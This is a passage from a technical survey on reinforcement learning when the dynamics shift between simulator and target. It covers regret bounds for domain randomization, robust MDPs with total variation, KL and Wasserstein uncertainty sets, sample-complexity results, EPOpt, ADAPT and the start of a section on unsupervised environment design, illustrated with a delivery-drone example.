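$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi^*,\theta)=O\!\left(\frac{DM^3\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of states. The bound grows only as the cube of $\log H$, so the loss per step becomes negligible in a long episode. Chen and colleagues say the dependence on $M$ and $\delta$ may not be the best possible.

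**Any finite family.** Some domains may be too similar to tell apart. In this case, the constructed policy assumes it is in the candidate domain that promises the highest long-run reward and follows the best policy for it. It drops that candidate only when the observed transitions differ too much from the predictions. As long as the predictions hold, the agent earns about what the most promising candidate offers, which is at least as much as the true domain does, so it needn't find out which domain it is in. The resulting bound is

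$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi^*,\theta)=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right).$$

The loss per step now falls roughly as $1/\sqrt H$.

These results describe growth rates and provide little information about any particular robot. With three domains, 100 states, $D=10$, $\delta=0.8$ and the unstated constants set to 1, the bound for any finite family becomes informative, by dropping below $H$, at about 31,000 steps. The bound for separated domains needs about five million.

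**Why $\sqrt H$ is unavoidable.** However it is trained, any history-dependent policy has regret of at least order $\sqrt{DMH}$ for some family and target, given enough domains and a long enough episode. The square root already appears with $M$ slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the others by a small margin $g$. Detecting that machine takes about $1/g^2$ plays per machine, or $M/g^2$ in all. If $g$ is about $\sqrt{M/H}$, the episode ends around the time the agent finds the good machine, and by then it has lost roughly $gH=\sqrt{MH}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of $M\sqrt D$, so better training or a better proof might still reduce the dependence on $M$ and $D$.

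**Infinite families.** A continuous range of friction contains infinitely many domains, and training will almost never draw the target exactly. Chen and colleagues use the probability $\nu_\epsilon$ of drawing a domain within a distance $\epsilon$ of the target instead of $1/M$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi^*,\theta)=O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e\,H\,\log(H\,\mathcal N)}}{\nu_\epsilon}+L\epsilon\right).$$

$L$ limits how quickly the trained policy's return changes between neighbouring domains. $\mathcal N$ and $d_e$ measure the family's complexity. $\mathcal N$ is the number of representative models needed to approximate every domain, and $d_e$, the eluder dimension, is roughly the number of observations that can surprise the agent before earlier ones determine the rest. If the neighbourhood covers a tenth of the range of each parameter, $\nu_\epsilon$ is 0.1 for one parameter and 0.00001 for five. Adding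 parameters to a randomized simulator can therefore make this guarantee useless.

The theorem also seems to need one more condition. Its proof uses the target's best return where it needs the best return of each sampled domain, and the two are interchangeable only if the best return also changes smoothly near the target. An example from the same paper shows what can go wrong. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 1 in a single domain and less than 0.25 in the other $4H+4$, where $H$ is the episode length. With $H=100$, trying the second action once loses more than 0.25 in 404 of the 405 domains and gains at most 50 in the remaining one, or about 0.12 when averaged over all 405. The average-optimal policy therefore never tries it. Its return is the same in every domain, and so smooth, but its regret in that one domain is $H/2$, so it grows in proportion to the episode length.

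### What training can provide before the target is known

Chen and colleagues assume that the designer can simulate every domain at will. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, assume that the designer can only sample training domains from the same unknown distribution that the target will come from. They normalize rewards so that an episode's total expected reward is at most 1, and distinguish two standards for a policy. A policy is near-optimal in expectation if its average return is close to that of the best single policy for the whole distribution. It is near-optimal in instance if its average regret is small.

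The instance standard can be impossible to meet without interaction in the target domain. Ye and colleagues construct domains with opposite best actions and prove that every policy has an average regret across them above some positive constant, no matter how well the designer knows the distribution. In some of their examples, the constant is at least 0.5, half of the largest possible total.

This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' result, which also uses no target data, because the two settings differ. Ye and colleagues' deployed policy chooses its action from only the current state and the step number. Chen and colleagues let the policy remember earlier events, and their regret is small only in comparison with a long episode. A drone that must choose its route without measuring the wind is closer to Ye and colleagues' setting, and its average regret is at least 7.67 − 6.67 = 1 with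 any route.

Near-optimality in expectation is achievable, and the number of training domains it requires grows much as the number of examples does in ordinary supervised learning. For an error of $\epsilon$, it grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the permitted error takes about four times as many domains. It is also proportional to a measure of how many different policies the designer is choosing between, which is roughly $d$ for a smooth policy with $d$ adjustable parameters. Near-optimality in expectation is a reasonable goal when each customer lives in a different valley and no drone visits the same valley twice.

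If the drone serves one valley for $K$ flights, it can learn between flights. This goes beyond zero-shot transfer, but training beforehand may still reduce the total regret over those flights. Ye and colleagues show that this benefit can be limited in the long run. They construct a set of domains where an algorithm that doesn't know the distribution eventually has at most 16 times the regret of any algorithm that knows it exactly. The agent keeps gaining experience in the target, and this eventually matters more than what it learned before deployment. They conjecture that the factor could be close to 1. A factor of 16 would still matter a great deal to a drone company, and training beforehand may help more in other sets of domains.

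For a fixed number of episodes, prior training can help much more. Ye and colleagues' algorithm, PCE (Policy Collection–Elimination), builds a small collection of policies that covers most domains, with each entry pairing a policy with its expected return. In the target, it runs the policy with the highest expected return and discards that entry if the actual returns don't match. For the drone, the entries would be the short route with a return of 10, the short route with 8, and the long route with 5. In a windy valley the short route earns only 2, so the drone discards both short-route entries and switches to the long route. Each flight before the switch adds 3 units of regret.

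Let $m_K$ be the smallest number of domains that together have a probability above $1-1/\sqrt K$. Over $K$ episodes, PCE's total regret is

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{m_K\,K\log^2K}+m_K\right).$$

A typical bound without prior training is of order $\sqrt{SAHK}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With three domains, 10,000 episodes and constants set to 1, PCE's bound is about 1,600, or 0.16 per episode. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, the bound without prior training is about 45,000, which is more than the agent could lose. PCE's advantage depends on a few domains having most of the probability. Ye and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, some distribution makes the regret at least of order $\sqrt{m_KK}$ or $K$, whichever is smaller.

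They conclude that when a large regret would be intolerable, a designer should look for a training environment close to the target rather than rely on training on a diverse set. But a designer who knows only the family may have no way to tell which environment is close.

### When the distribution of domains has changed

An agent that learns to identify domains also learns where to explore, and it may explore in the wrong places if training concentrated on a few common domains. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, by Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), addresses this problem for meta-policies, which keep their memory over several episodes in the same domain, explore in the early episodes and use what they learn there in the later ones.

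They analyse a simplified search. The agent explores until it reaches a hidden goal at the end of an episode, and afterwards returns there every time. If exploration ends at goal $g$ with probability $d(g)$, the search takes $1/d(g)$ episodes on average. Suppose there are 100 possible goals, and 10 of them make up 99% of training. The best exploration depends on how often the goal is really among the other 90. Working out the average search length for three levels of preparation gives:

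| Share of the 90 rare goals that the agent prepared for | Real share 1% | Real share 20% | Real share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.8 | 88.1 | 350.9 |
| 20% | 26.3 | 50.0 | 137.5 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The search is slow when a large change exceeds what the agent prepared for, but preparing for the largest possible change makes the search six times longer than necessary when nothing has changed.

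Ajay and colleagues therefore train a meta-policy for each of several levels $\epsilon$ instead of choosing one level in advance. During training, an adversary changes the distribution of tasks to increase the meta-policy's regret, while keeping the divergence from the original distribution below $\epsilon$. The adversary can reweight the existing tasks or generate new ones from a learned model. After training, the agent chooses among the meta-policies by Thompson sampling, which picks each one with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far.

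The experiments covered four simulated tasks. In three, the agent had to find an unknown target location, and in the fourth it had to navigate through an unknown wind. On shifted distributions, the method matched or beat three standard meta-learning algorithms, and its lead widened as the shift grew. It also did better than committing to a single level beforehand. Every method received 250 meta-episodes from the new distribution, each consisting of several ordinary episodes. A company moving its drone fleet to a new coast could collect that much experience, but a single drone on its first flight there could not. Only the wind task varied the dynamics. The adversary generated new tasks from a model of the training tasks, so any effect missing from all the training tasks would probably be missing from the new ones too.

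### When the evidence comes too late

Inferring the domain takes time because the agent must gather evidence by acting. Suppose a robot must decide whether an action succeeds 50% or 90% of the time. After ten tries, it will be wrong about 6% of the time. To tell 50% from 60% with the same reliability, it needs more than 200 tries, so a 50-step episode will end too soon. A mistake may do little harm in that case, because domains that similar often have similar best policies. It does much more harm when domains that differ only slightly in the early evidence differ greatly in what happens later.

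Irreversible actions are worse because more time doesn't help. Chen and colleagues give an example with $M$ doors, where a different door leads to a permanent reward in each domain and all the others lead to a permanent zero. The agent has no information about which door is right before it chooses. With ten doors and 100 steps, the right door gives a total reward of 98, and the best available policy gets 88.2 less than that on average. Their bounds don't cover this example because the agent can't go back, which means the diameter isn't finite. For the same reason, they don't cover tasks in which a drone can crash for good. If the drone discovers that the wind is strong only by crashing, it can no longer use that information.

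Two domains can also look identical in the place where the agent gathers its evidence. Ceriscioli and Mohan give an example in which two different interventions turn the same fair coin into the same biased one. The interventions give different results only when the starting probabilities change. For the drone, suppose the air is normally calm 50% of the time at the launch pad and 90% of the time over the water. After a change in the weather, the pad is calm 75% of the time. One possible cause turns half of the gusty moments calm in both places, which makes the water calm 95% of the time. Another turns every gusty moment calm and half of the calm moments gusty, which leaves the water calm only 55% of the time. Both give 75% at the pad, so the drone cannot distinguish them by hovering there. It can find out only by flying over the water, and the knowledge is useful only if it still has enough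 battery to turn back.

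## Training against worst-case dynamics

A drone that can't identify the wind in time needs a policy that performs acceptably in any wind it may meet. Robust MDPs are the standard framework for training such a policy. The designer starts from nominal dynamics $P^0$, the single best estimate of the transition probabilities, and defines an uncertainty set around $P^0$ that contains all the transition probabilities the policy must allow for. Training maximizes the worst-case return over this set. If the target's dynamics lie in the set, the policy's expected return there is at least this worst-case value.

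### The robust Bellman update

Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected discounted return that any policy can achieve from state $s$. In an ordinary MDP it satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^0(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

A robust MDP replaces the average over next states with the lowest average that the uncertainty set permits. Write $\mathcal U(s,a)$ for the set of next-state distributions allowed after action $a$ in state $s$. Then

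$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{q\in\,\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $V$ now stands for the best worst-case return. To derive this, split the return into the first reward and everything after the next state. Awad and colleagues define the worst case so that the transition probabilities may change from step to step. The choice of $q$ at the first step then places no restriction on later choices, and the worst case from each next state $s'$ is simply $V(s')$. Only the minimization over the first $q$ remains.

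Robust value iteration starts with $V=0$ and repeatedly updates every state. If two versions of $V$ differ by at most $c$, their updates differ by at most $\gamma c$, so each sweep over the states multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, values can't exceed 10, and 66 sweeps bring the error below 0.01.

Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ordinary average is

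$$0.6\times10+0.3\times6+0.1\times0=7.8.$$

Now suppose the uncertainty set lets up to 0.2 of the probability move from some outcomes to others. The most damaging move takes all 0.2 from the best state and gives it to the worst:

$$0.4\times10+0.3\times6+0.3\times0=5.8.$$

The robust update uses a value of 5.8 for the first action, where the ordinary update uses 7.8. A second action that leads for certain to the state worth 6 then looks better, but only if the designer trusts its dynamics completely. With the same allowance of 0.2, the worst case sends the agent to the state worth 0 one time in five, which lowers the second action's value to 4.8. The designer can give each action its own allowance, and this choice may matter as much as the nominal probabilities.

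### Total variation, KL and Wasserstein sets

The allowance in the example is a total variation distance. It is one of three common ways to measure how far a distribution $q$ may move from the nominal distribution $p$:

$$\text{total variation:}\quad \tfrac12\sum_{s'}|q(s')-p(s')|\le\rho,$$

$$\text{KL:}\quad \sum_{s'}q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}\le\delta,$$

$$\text{Wasserstein:}\quad \min_{c}\sum_{x,y}c(x,y)\,\lVert x-y\rVert\le w.$$

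In the Wasserstein formula, $c(x,y)$ is the amount of probability moved from state $x$ to state $y$, and the minimum is over all ways of turning $p$ into $q$.

An algorithm doesn't have to search through every distribution in a set. For total variation, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent problem with a single unknown number $\alpha$, which lies between the lowest and highest values of $V$:

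$$\min_{q}\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')=\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\mathbb E_{p}\big[\min(V,\alpha)\big]-\rho\big(\alpha-\min V\big)\Big\}.$$

In the example the best choice is $\alpha=10$, which gives $7.8-0.2\times10=5.8$ again.

Finding the worst case in the KL set also reduces to a search over one number $\lambda$. The worst-case distribution multiplies each nominal probability by $\exp(-V/\lambda)$ and rescales, which shifts probability from high-value outcomes to low-value ones. With nominal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a KL radius of 0.17 is just large enough to include the distribution 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The worst distribution in that set is about 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29, with an average value of 5.76.

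A KL set can never include an outcome that has zero nominal probability, because the ratio $q/p$ would be infinite, but a total variation set can. If some state elsewhere in the problem is worth −5, the worst case under total variation can send the agent there 20% of the time, even if the simulator never does after this action. The update then falls from 5.8 to 4.8, while the KL figure stays at 5.76. This is a reason to be wary of KL sets when the simulator may be missing real effects.

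Wasserstein sets also allow new outcomes, but the farther probability moves, the less of it can move. Suppose the three states lie in a row, one metre apart, with values 10, 6 and 0 in that order, and the radius is 0.2 metres. Moving probability from the middle state to the worst one lowers its value by 6 per metre, more than any other move. In the worst case, 0.2 of the probability therefore moves that way, and the average falls to 6.6.

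This geometry helps with choosing a radius. Awad and colleagues consider a next state of the form $f(s,a,\theta)$ plus noise, where $f$ changes by at most $L_\theta$ per unit of $\theta$. If the designer knows $\theta$ to within $\varepsilon$, a Wasserstein radius of $L_\theta\varepsilon$ is large enough to include the true dynamics. If a drone's wind estimate may be off by 2 metres per second, and each metre per second moves the drone at most 0.1 metres further per step, the radius is 0.2 metres. Where states are at least one metre apart, the same argument gives a total variation radius of 0.2, but the conversion discards the distances between states, and the update becomes 5.8 instead of 6.6.

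Some methods replace the hard boundary with a penalty. They consider every distribution and minimize the expected $V$ plus $\beta$ times the distribution's divergence from $p$. With a KL penalty, the minimum has the closed form $-\beta\log\mathbb E_p[\exp(-V/\beta)]$, which is 6.52 in the example for $\beta=5$. This takes less computation than finding the worst case in the KL set, though users may find a penalty weight harder to justify than a radius.

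### Separate worst cases and excess caution

The robust update minimizes separately at every state and action. This is correct only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that any distribution allowed at one state and action can occur together with any distribution allowed at another. Similarly, two parameters that vary independently within their own ranges fill a rectangle.

Many real families aren't rectangular because one hidden quantity affects the dynamics everywhere. Suppose a drone needs a west wind on the way out and an east wind on the way back. On each leg the wind is westerly with probability $p$ and easterly otherwise. The designer knows that $p$ is either 0.2 or 0.8 and is the same on both legs. The drone succeeds with probability

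$$p(1-p)=0.2\times0.8=0.16$$

in both domains. A rectangular set also allows $p=0.2$ on the way out with $p=0.8$ on the way back, so the calculated probability of success is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$.

The 0.04 figure is a valid lower bound because the rectangular set contains both real domains along with some impossible combinations, and adding members to a set can't raise its minimum. But optimizing this bound can lead to a bad choice. If another route succeeds with probability 0.10 in every wind, robust training selects it, although the first route succeeds with probability 0.16 in either domain. The error also compounds over repeated trips. Three round trips in a row on the first route succeed with probability 0.0041 in either domain, but taking the worst cases separately gives 0.000064.

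In exchange, the designer can calculate backwards one step at a time. On the return leg alone, the worst value of $p$ is 0.8, and a rectangular method can store that result before working on the outward leg. If $p$ must be the same on both legs, the value chosen for the return leg also applies to the outward leg, so the worst case depends on the whole flight. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, one sweep of the rectangular method solves 4,000 small, separate minimizations.

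Rectangularity also removes any benefit from inferring the domain. In a rectangular set, the worst-case wind on a drone's return flight doesn't depend on the wind on the way out, so the drone gains nothing by hovering to measure the wind. Liu and Xu prove that, for their version, there is an optimal policy with a fixed action for each state and step. Such a policy suits conditions that may change at every step. If the domain stays fixed throughout an episode, and the episode is long enough to identify it, a history-dependent policy may do much better.

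### How much data the nominal dynamics require

So far we have assumed that the designer knows $P^0$. Usually the designer has to estimate it from samples of the source, which adds error to whatever shift the set is meant to cover. The amount of data needed depends on how the designer can collect it.

The most convenient source of samples is a generative model, a simulator that can start in any state with any action. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) draws the same number of samples for every state and action, estimates $P^0$ from the observed frequencies, and runs robust value iteration with a KL set of radius $\delta$ around the estimate. It then bounds the number of samples needed for a policy whose worst-case return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The bound depends on $\delta$, the discount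 factor $\gamma$, and the smallest positive transition probability $p_\wedge$.

For $\gamma=0.9$ and $p_\wedge=0.1$, their formulas give the following numbers of samples per state and action, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The middle column shows how many samples are enough for their algorithm. With fewer samples than the right column shows, every algorithm fails with probability above 1/8 on some problem, at least when $\epsilon$ is small.

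| KL radius $\delta$ | Enough for their algorithm | Needed by any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.01 | $1{,}000/\epsilon^2$ | $1{,}000/\epsilon^2$ |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | $10{,}000\sqrt\delta/\epsilon^2$ | $1{,}000/\epsilon^2$ |
| 0.1 to 1 | $10{,}000\sqrt\delta/\epsilon^2$ | $10{,}000\,\delta/\epsilon^2$ |
| 1 to 2.30 | $10{,}000\,e^\delta/\epsilon^2$ | $10{,}000\,e^\delta/\epsilon^2$ |
| 2.30 and above | 10 | 10 |

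With a very small set, the algorithm needs about $1{,}000/\epsilon^2$ samples, the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger sets require more samples because the worst case puts more weight on rare outcomes, whose probabilities are hard to estimate. The number of samples then drops sharply at $\delta=\log(1/p_\wedge)=2.30$. From that point the set allows any possible next state to become certain, so the algorithm only has to learn which next states can occur. In the earlier example with values 10, 6 and 0, the update would be 0. A set this large is probably useless to the drone company, because the algorithm would treat any action with some chance of a crash as a certain crash.

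The upper and lower bounds can be far apart when some transitions are very rare. Wang and colleagues state that the gap is at most the larger of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $(1-\gamma)/p_\wedge$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $p_\wedge=0.00001$, that limit is a factor of 1,000, but their own formulas differ by a factor of about 10,000 when the radius is just under 0.01. The amount of data such problems need is therefore uncertain over a wider range than the stated limit suggests.

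Total variation sets behave differently. According to an earlier result that Wang and colleagues review, learning with a generative model takes about

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\min\Big\{\frac1\rho,\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big\}$$

samples per state and action. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=0.2$, this is $500/\epsilon^2$, half the cost of the ordinary problem. The worst case can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\rho$ at every step, so the advantage of a good position lasts only about $1/\rho$ steps. Values then differ less between states and are easier to estimate.

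### Learning by acting in the source

A designer can't start a laboratory robot in an arbitrary state. The robot has to reach each state by acting, and it may rarely reach the states that matter most in the target. Suppose an action leads to a tumble once in a million tries in the source. With a radius of 0.2, a total variation set lets the probability of a tumble rise to 20%, and a KL set to about 2.2%. The robot may need a million tries in the source to tumble once, and many more to learn how to recover.

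Liu, Wang and Xu (2024) show in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* that this can make learning impossible. They measure how far the worst-case return of the policy used in each training episode falls short of the best achievable, averaged over $K$ episodes. For total variation sets, they construct two problems such that every algorithm has an average shortfall of order $\rho H$ on at least one of them, however large $K$ is. With $\rho=0.2$ and $H=100$ steps, that is on the order of 20 out of a possible 100.

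Their positive results need a fail state, such as a crash, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave. In the worst case, crashes are then more likely, but the agent needs no skill after a crash because nothing it does there matters.

They also assume linear dynamics in the following sense. Each state and action has $d$ known, non-negative features that add up to 1, and its next-state distribution is a mixture of $d$ unknown distributions with the features as weights. The uncertainty set allows each of those distributions to move by a total variation distance of $\rho$. Many states and actions share the same few distributions, so the bounds don't grow with the number of states. For large $K$, the new algorithm, We-DRIVE-U, has an average suboptimality of at most

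$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{dH\min\{1/\rho,\,H\}}{\sqrt K}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithms. The lower bound, which applies to every algorithm, is smaller by a factor of only $\sqrt H$. With $d=10$, $H=100$, $\rho=0.2$ and constants set to 1, reaching an average suboptimality of 1 takes 25 million episodes by the upper bound and at least 250,000 by the lower. Liu and Xu's earlier bound of order $d^2H^2/\sqrt K$ would require a trillion. We-DRIVE-U also changes its policy only about 26,000 times in those 25 million episodes, which helps where each change needs a safety check.

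Not every task has a fail state. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, replace the fail-state assumption with a measure of how hard the source is to explore. Their supremal visitation ratio, $C_{vr}$, is the largest factor by which a policy visits any state more often under its worst-case dynamics than in the source. If a state can be reached only by a tumble whose probability is one in a million in the source and 20% under the worst-case dynamics, the ratio is at least 200,000.

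Their algorithm, ORBIT, keeps a count of every transition it has seen in a problem with finitely many states and actions. Before each episode it runs the robust update backwards from the last step, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It then follows the resulting policy for one episode and updates the counts. For total variation sets, the total regret against the best robust policy is at most about

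$$\sqrt{C_{vr}\,S^3A\,H^4K},$$

with $S$ states and $A$ actions, once $K$ is large. No algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{C_{vr}K}$ on every problem, so a ratio 100 times larger takes about 100 times as many episodes for the same accuracy. He and colleagues also construct problems where the ratio is $4^A$, or about a million for ten actions.

In a small simulated task, ORBIT's policies fell further behind the best robust policy as the ratio grew. In another, an ordinary policy's performance dropped quickly as the researchers perturbed the dynamics, and every robust policy beat it once the perturbation exceeded 0.6. ORBIT also beat its non-robust counterpart in most tests on Frozen Lake, a grid game where the agent must cross ice without falling into holes. All of these problems were small enough to count every transition.

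Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) argue in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* that rarely visited states cause trouble for total variation sets but not for KL sets or for $\chi^2$ sets, which limit $\sum(q-p)^2/p$. But the lower bound from He and colleagues covers all three. For $\chi^2$ sets, the disagreement may be smaller than it seems. A $\chi^2$ radius of 0.2 can raise a one-in-a-million probability to at most about 0.045%, and raising it to 10% would take a radius of about 10,000. Ghosh and colleagues' bound is about $H^5(1+\sigma)SA/\epsilon^2$ samples for a radius of $\sigma$, so it also becomes large when a very rare state can become common.

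Their claim is harder to accept for KL sets. The bound there is

$$\frac{H^5e^{2H^2}SA}{P_{\min}\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy. Rare transitions therefore still increase the cost, and for an episode of only five steps the exponential factor exceeds $10^{21}$. A designer who expects the target to visit states that the source rarely reaches should start some training episodes in those states, if the equipment allows it.

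### Keeping each domain in one piece

Training on complete simulated domains avoids the impossible combinations in a rectangular set. In the two-leg flight, each simulated episode uses one value of $p$ for both legs, so the drone succeeds 16% of the time in both domains. The designer can still give extra weight to bad results.

EPOpt, the tail-average method of Rajeswaran and colleagues, runs one episode in each of a batch of sampled domains and updates the policy on only the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of the episodes. In their main experiment, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards with a torso whose mass could vary from 3 to 9 units. Policies trained at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 tended to fall over when the mass changed slightly. An EPOpt policy, trained with $\epsilon=0.1$ on masses drawn from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, stayed upright and performed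 well across the whole range.

EPOpt also tests a policy trained with mass fixed while friction, damping and joint inertia varied. This policy coped with different masses better than one trained in a single simulated domain, so robustness to some errors may carry over to others. This simulated result is encouraging, but EPOpt provides no lower bound on performance for a target outside its training distribution. Even within that distribution, the worst tenth of sampled episodes may include none from a very rare domain.

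*Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) divides the domains into groups and applies the worst case only to the groups. In its group-robust latent MDP, the environment draws a hidden group and then a hidden domain within it. The agent keeps a belief about the group, and training maximizes the expected return under the worst belief within a set distance of the agent's own. Within each group, training still averages returns over the domains.

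In the earlier example of the drone with three routes, suppose sheltered sites are equally likely to have calm or moderate wind, and exposed sites are equally likely to have moderate or strong wind. The drone assigns equal probability to the two kinds of site.

| Route | Sheltered average | Exposed average | Belief may move by 0.2 | Any belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 5 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Middle | 7.75 | 5.25 | 6 | 5.25 |
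| Long | 6 | 5.5 | 5.65 | 5.5 |

The short route is best if the probability of an exposed site can rise from 0.5 to 0.7, but the long route is best if it can rise to 1. Even then the long route scores 5.5, compared with its worst-case return of 5, because an exposed site sometimes has only moderate wind. In tests on simulated robots and a football game, Xu and colleagues found that their method handled errors in the agent's belief better than standard robust methods did. But the method protects only the average return within each group, so the wind at an exposed site can still be strong on the day of delivery. The designer also has to choose groups that reflect how the domains vary together.

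### Bounding the path instead of the return

If the target's dynamics differ from the source's by a small, bounded amount, a controller may be able to correct the difference during the run. *ADAPT* (Harrison, Garg and colleagues, 2017) combines such a controller with a policy trained entirely in simulation. While the robot is running, the policy and the simulator produce a planned path, and the controller repeatedly solves a short planning problem to steer the real robot back whenever it drifts. This method guarantees that the robot stays inside a tube around the planned path.

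The size of the tube follows from simple arithmetic in one dimension. Suppose the unmodelled wind pushes the drone by at most 0.2 metres per step, and the controller removes half of the existing error at each step. The error $e_t$ then satisfies

$$|e_{t+1}|\le0.5\,|e_t|+0.2,$$

so a drone that starts on the path never drifts more than $0.2/(1-0.5)=0.4$ metres from it. If the planned path stays at least 0.4 metres from every wall, the drone can't hit one.

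ADAPT's guarantee covers limits on states and controls, and bounds how much reward the robot loses compared with the source. The guarantee requires the difference in dynamics to be bounded and to change smoothly. In tests on two simulated vehicles with four types of disturbance, ADAPT earned between 50% and 300% more reward on average than using the policy directly.

Solving a robust MDP can produce a new route when the wind makes the old one a poor choice. ADAPT keeps the route that suited the simulator and corrects the drift, so it fits cases where the source's best path is still good in the target. The company's short route over water doesn't meet that condition, because it returns only 2 in strong wind even if the drone follows it as planned. With ADAPT, the drone also needs enough motor power to make the corrections and sensors that detect the drift in time.

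### A smaller set around a better estimate

Awad and colleagues reduce excess caution by centring a smaller uncertainty set on an estimate of the target. They estimate the target's next-state distribution by maximum likelihood from a limited number of target samples, constrained by side information about how the target relates to the source. They then run robust value iteration, using total variation distance to define the set around this estimate.

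Suppose an action succeeds half the time in the source domain and in nine of ten trials in the target domain. The estimate of its success probability from the target samples alone is 0.9. If the designer assumes that the probabilities in the two domains differ by at most 0.3, the estimate falls to 0.8. This is an improvement if the true target probability is 0.75. If it is 0.9, the side information is wrong, and the estimate will stay at 0.8 however much data is collected.

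The designer may have other side information, such as a limit on the average speed or energy loss, or on how many times more likely each outcome can be in the target than in the source. The designer may also know that only some parameters have changed, which leaves fewer to estimate. A new payload, for instance, may not change the robot's geometry. If $d_0$ unknowns remain and there are $n$ samples for each state and action, a set of radius proportional to $\sqrt{d_0/n}$ contains the target with high probability. Halving $d_0$ shrinks the radius by 29%, as much as doubling $n$ would.

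Let $\Delta$ be the largest total variation error in the estimate at any state and action. For rewards between 0 and 1, the learned policy's worst-case return around the true target falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{4\Delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is $400\Delta$, and since values can't exceed 10, it is informative only for errors below 0.025. The bound shows that the loss goes to zero as the estimate improves, but it will rarely give a useful guarantee for a policy learned from a small sample.

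Awad and colleagues tested the method on six standard tasks, including Frozen Lake, a taxi that collects a passenger, and a cart that balances a pole. They varied the target data from 1 to 10,000 samples per state and action, repeated each experiment 20 times, and used a robust radius of either 0 or 0.1. In Frozen Lake, away from the edges of the grid, a move took the agent where it intended about 12% of the time in the source and 58% in the target. The total variation distance between the source and target transition distributions there is about 0.46, so a set centred on the source needs a radius of 0.56 to cover everything within 0.1 of the target.

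Estimates that used side information led to better performance in the target than estimates from the samples alone, including when both started from the source dynamics. The source-centred set performed poorly on the cart task, which is consistent with the criticism that it is too cautious. The new method also beat four alternatives, two that used only target data and two that also used source data. The best version limited how much more likely each outcome could be in the target than in the source.

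These gains are probably larger than a designer should expect. Awad and colleagues computed the side information from the true target dynamics, which a designer wouldn't know. In the best version, each limit was the true ratio of target to source probability, plus 1, so anyone with the limits and the source dynamics could recover the target exactly. One competing method also received true ratios, which makes that comparison fairer. The cart task was also artificial, because its transitions led mainly to randomly chosen states instead of following the physics of a cart. In practice, the limits would have to come from calibration or manufacturing tolerances. Loose limits would reduce the gain, and limits that are too tight could exclude the target from the set, in which case the worst-case guarantee would no longer apply.

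## Training on the domains with the highest regret

In a large family, nobody knows in advance which domains will give a policy its highest regret, and those domains change as the policy learns. Dennis and colleagues proposed having a program search for them during training, which they called unsupervised environment design (UED). The designer supplies a simulator with adjustable parameters. An adversary, which may be a learning program, picks the parameter values, and the policy trains in the resulting domains.

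### The game between policy and adversary

The adversary chooses a distribution $\Lambda$ over the family to make the policy's regret as large as possible, while the policy tries to keep it small:

$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\theta)\right].$$

Regret is zero in unsolvable domains, such as the storm, and in those the policy has mastered, so the adversary gains no reward by choosing them. If the adversary received the same reward for every domain, it could choose at random, and the method would reduce to domain randomization.

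At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone, and the policy has the smallest possible maximum regret. In the drone example, the policy takes the middle route and the adversary might choose calm air 45% of the time and strong wind 55%. Against this mixture, the average regret is 1.65 for the short route, 1.5 for the middle route and 1.8 for the long route, so switching routes would increase the policy's regret. The adversary can't increase it by changing the mixture, because the middle route's regret never exceeds 1.5.

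Training may not reach this equilibrium. If the adversary always chooses the single worst wind for the current policy, a policy on the short route meets strong wind and switches to the long route. The adversary then chooses calm air, the policy switches back, and the cycle repeats without ever reaching the middle route. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that a policy at equilibrium can solve every solvable domain if the reward separates success from failure clearly enough. The original theorem by Dennis and colleagues also assumes that a single policy can succeed in every solvable domain.

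### PAIRED: a second agent as the standard

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates regret with a second agent. The protagonist is the policy the designer wants, and the antagonist provides the comparison. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary outputs parameter values, which fix a domain.
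2. The protagonist and the antagonist each run several episodes there.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's mean return.
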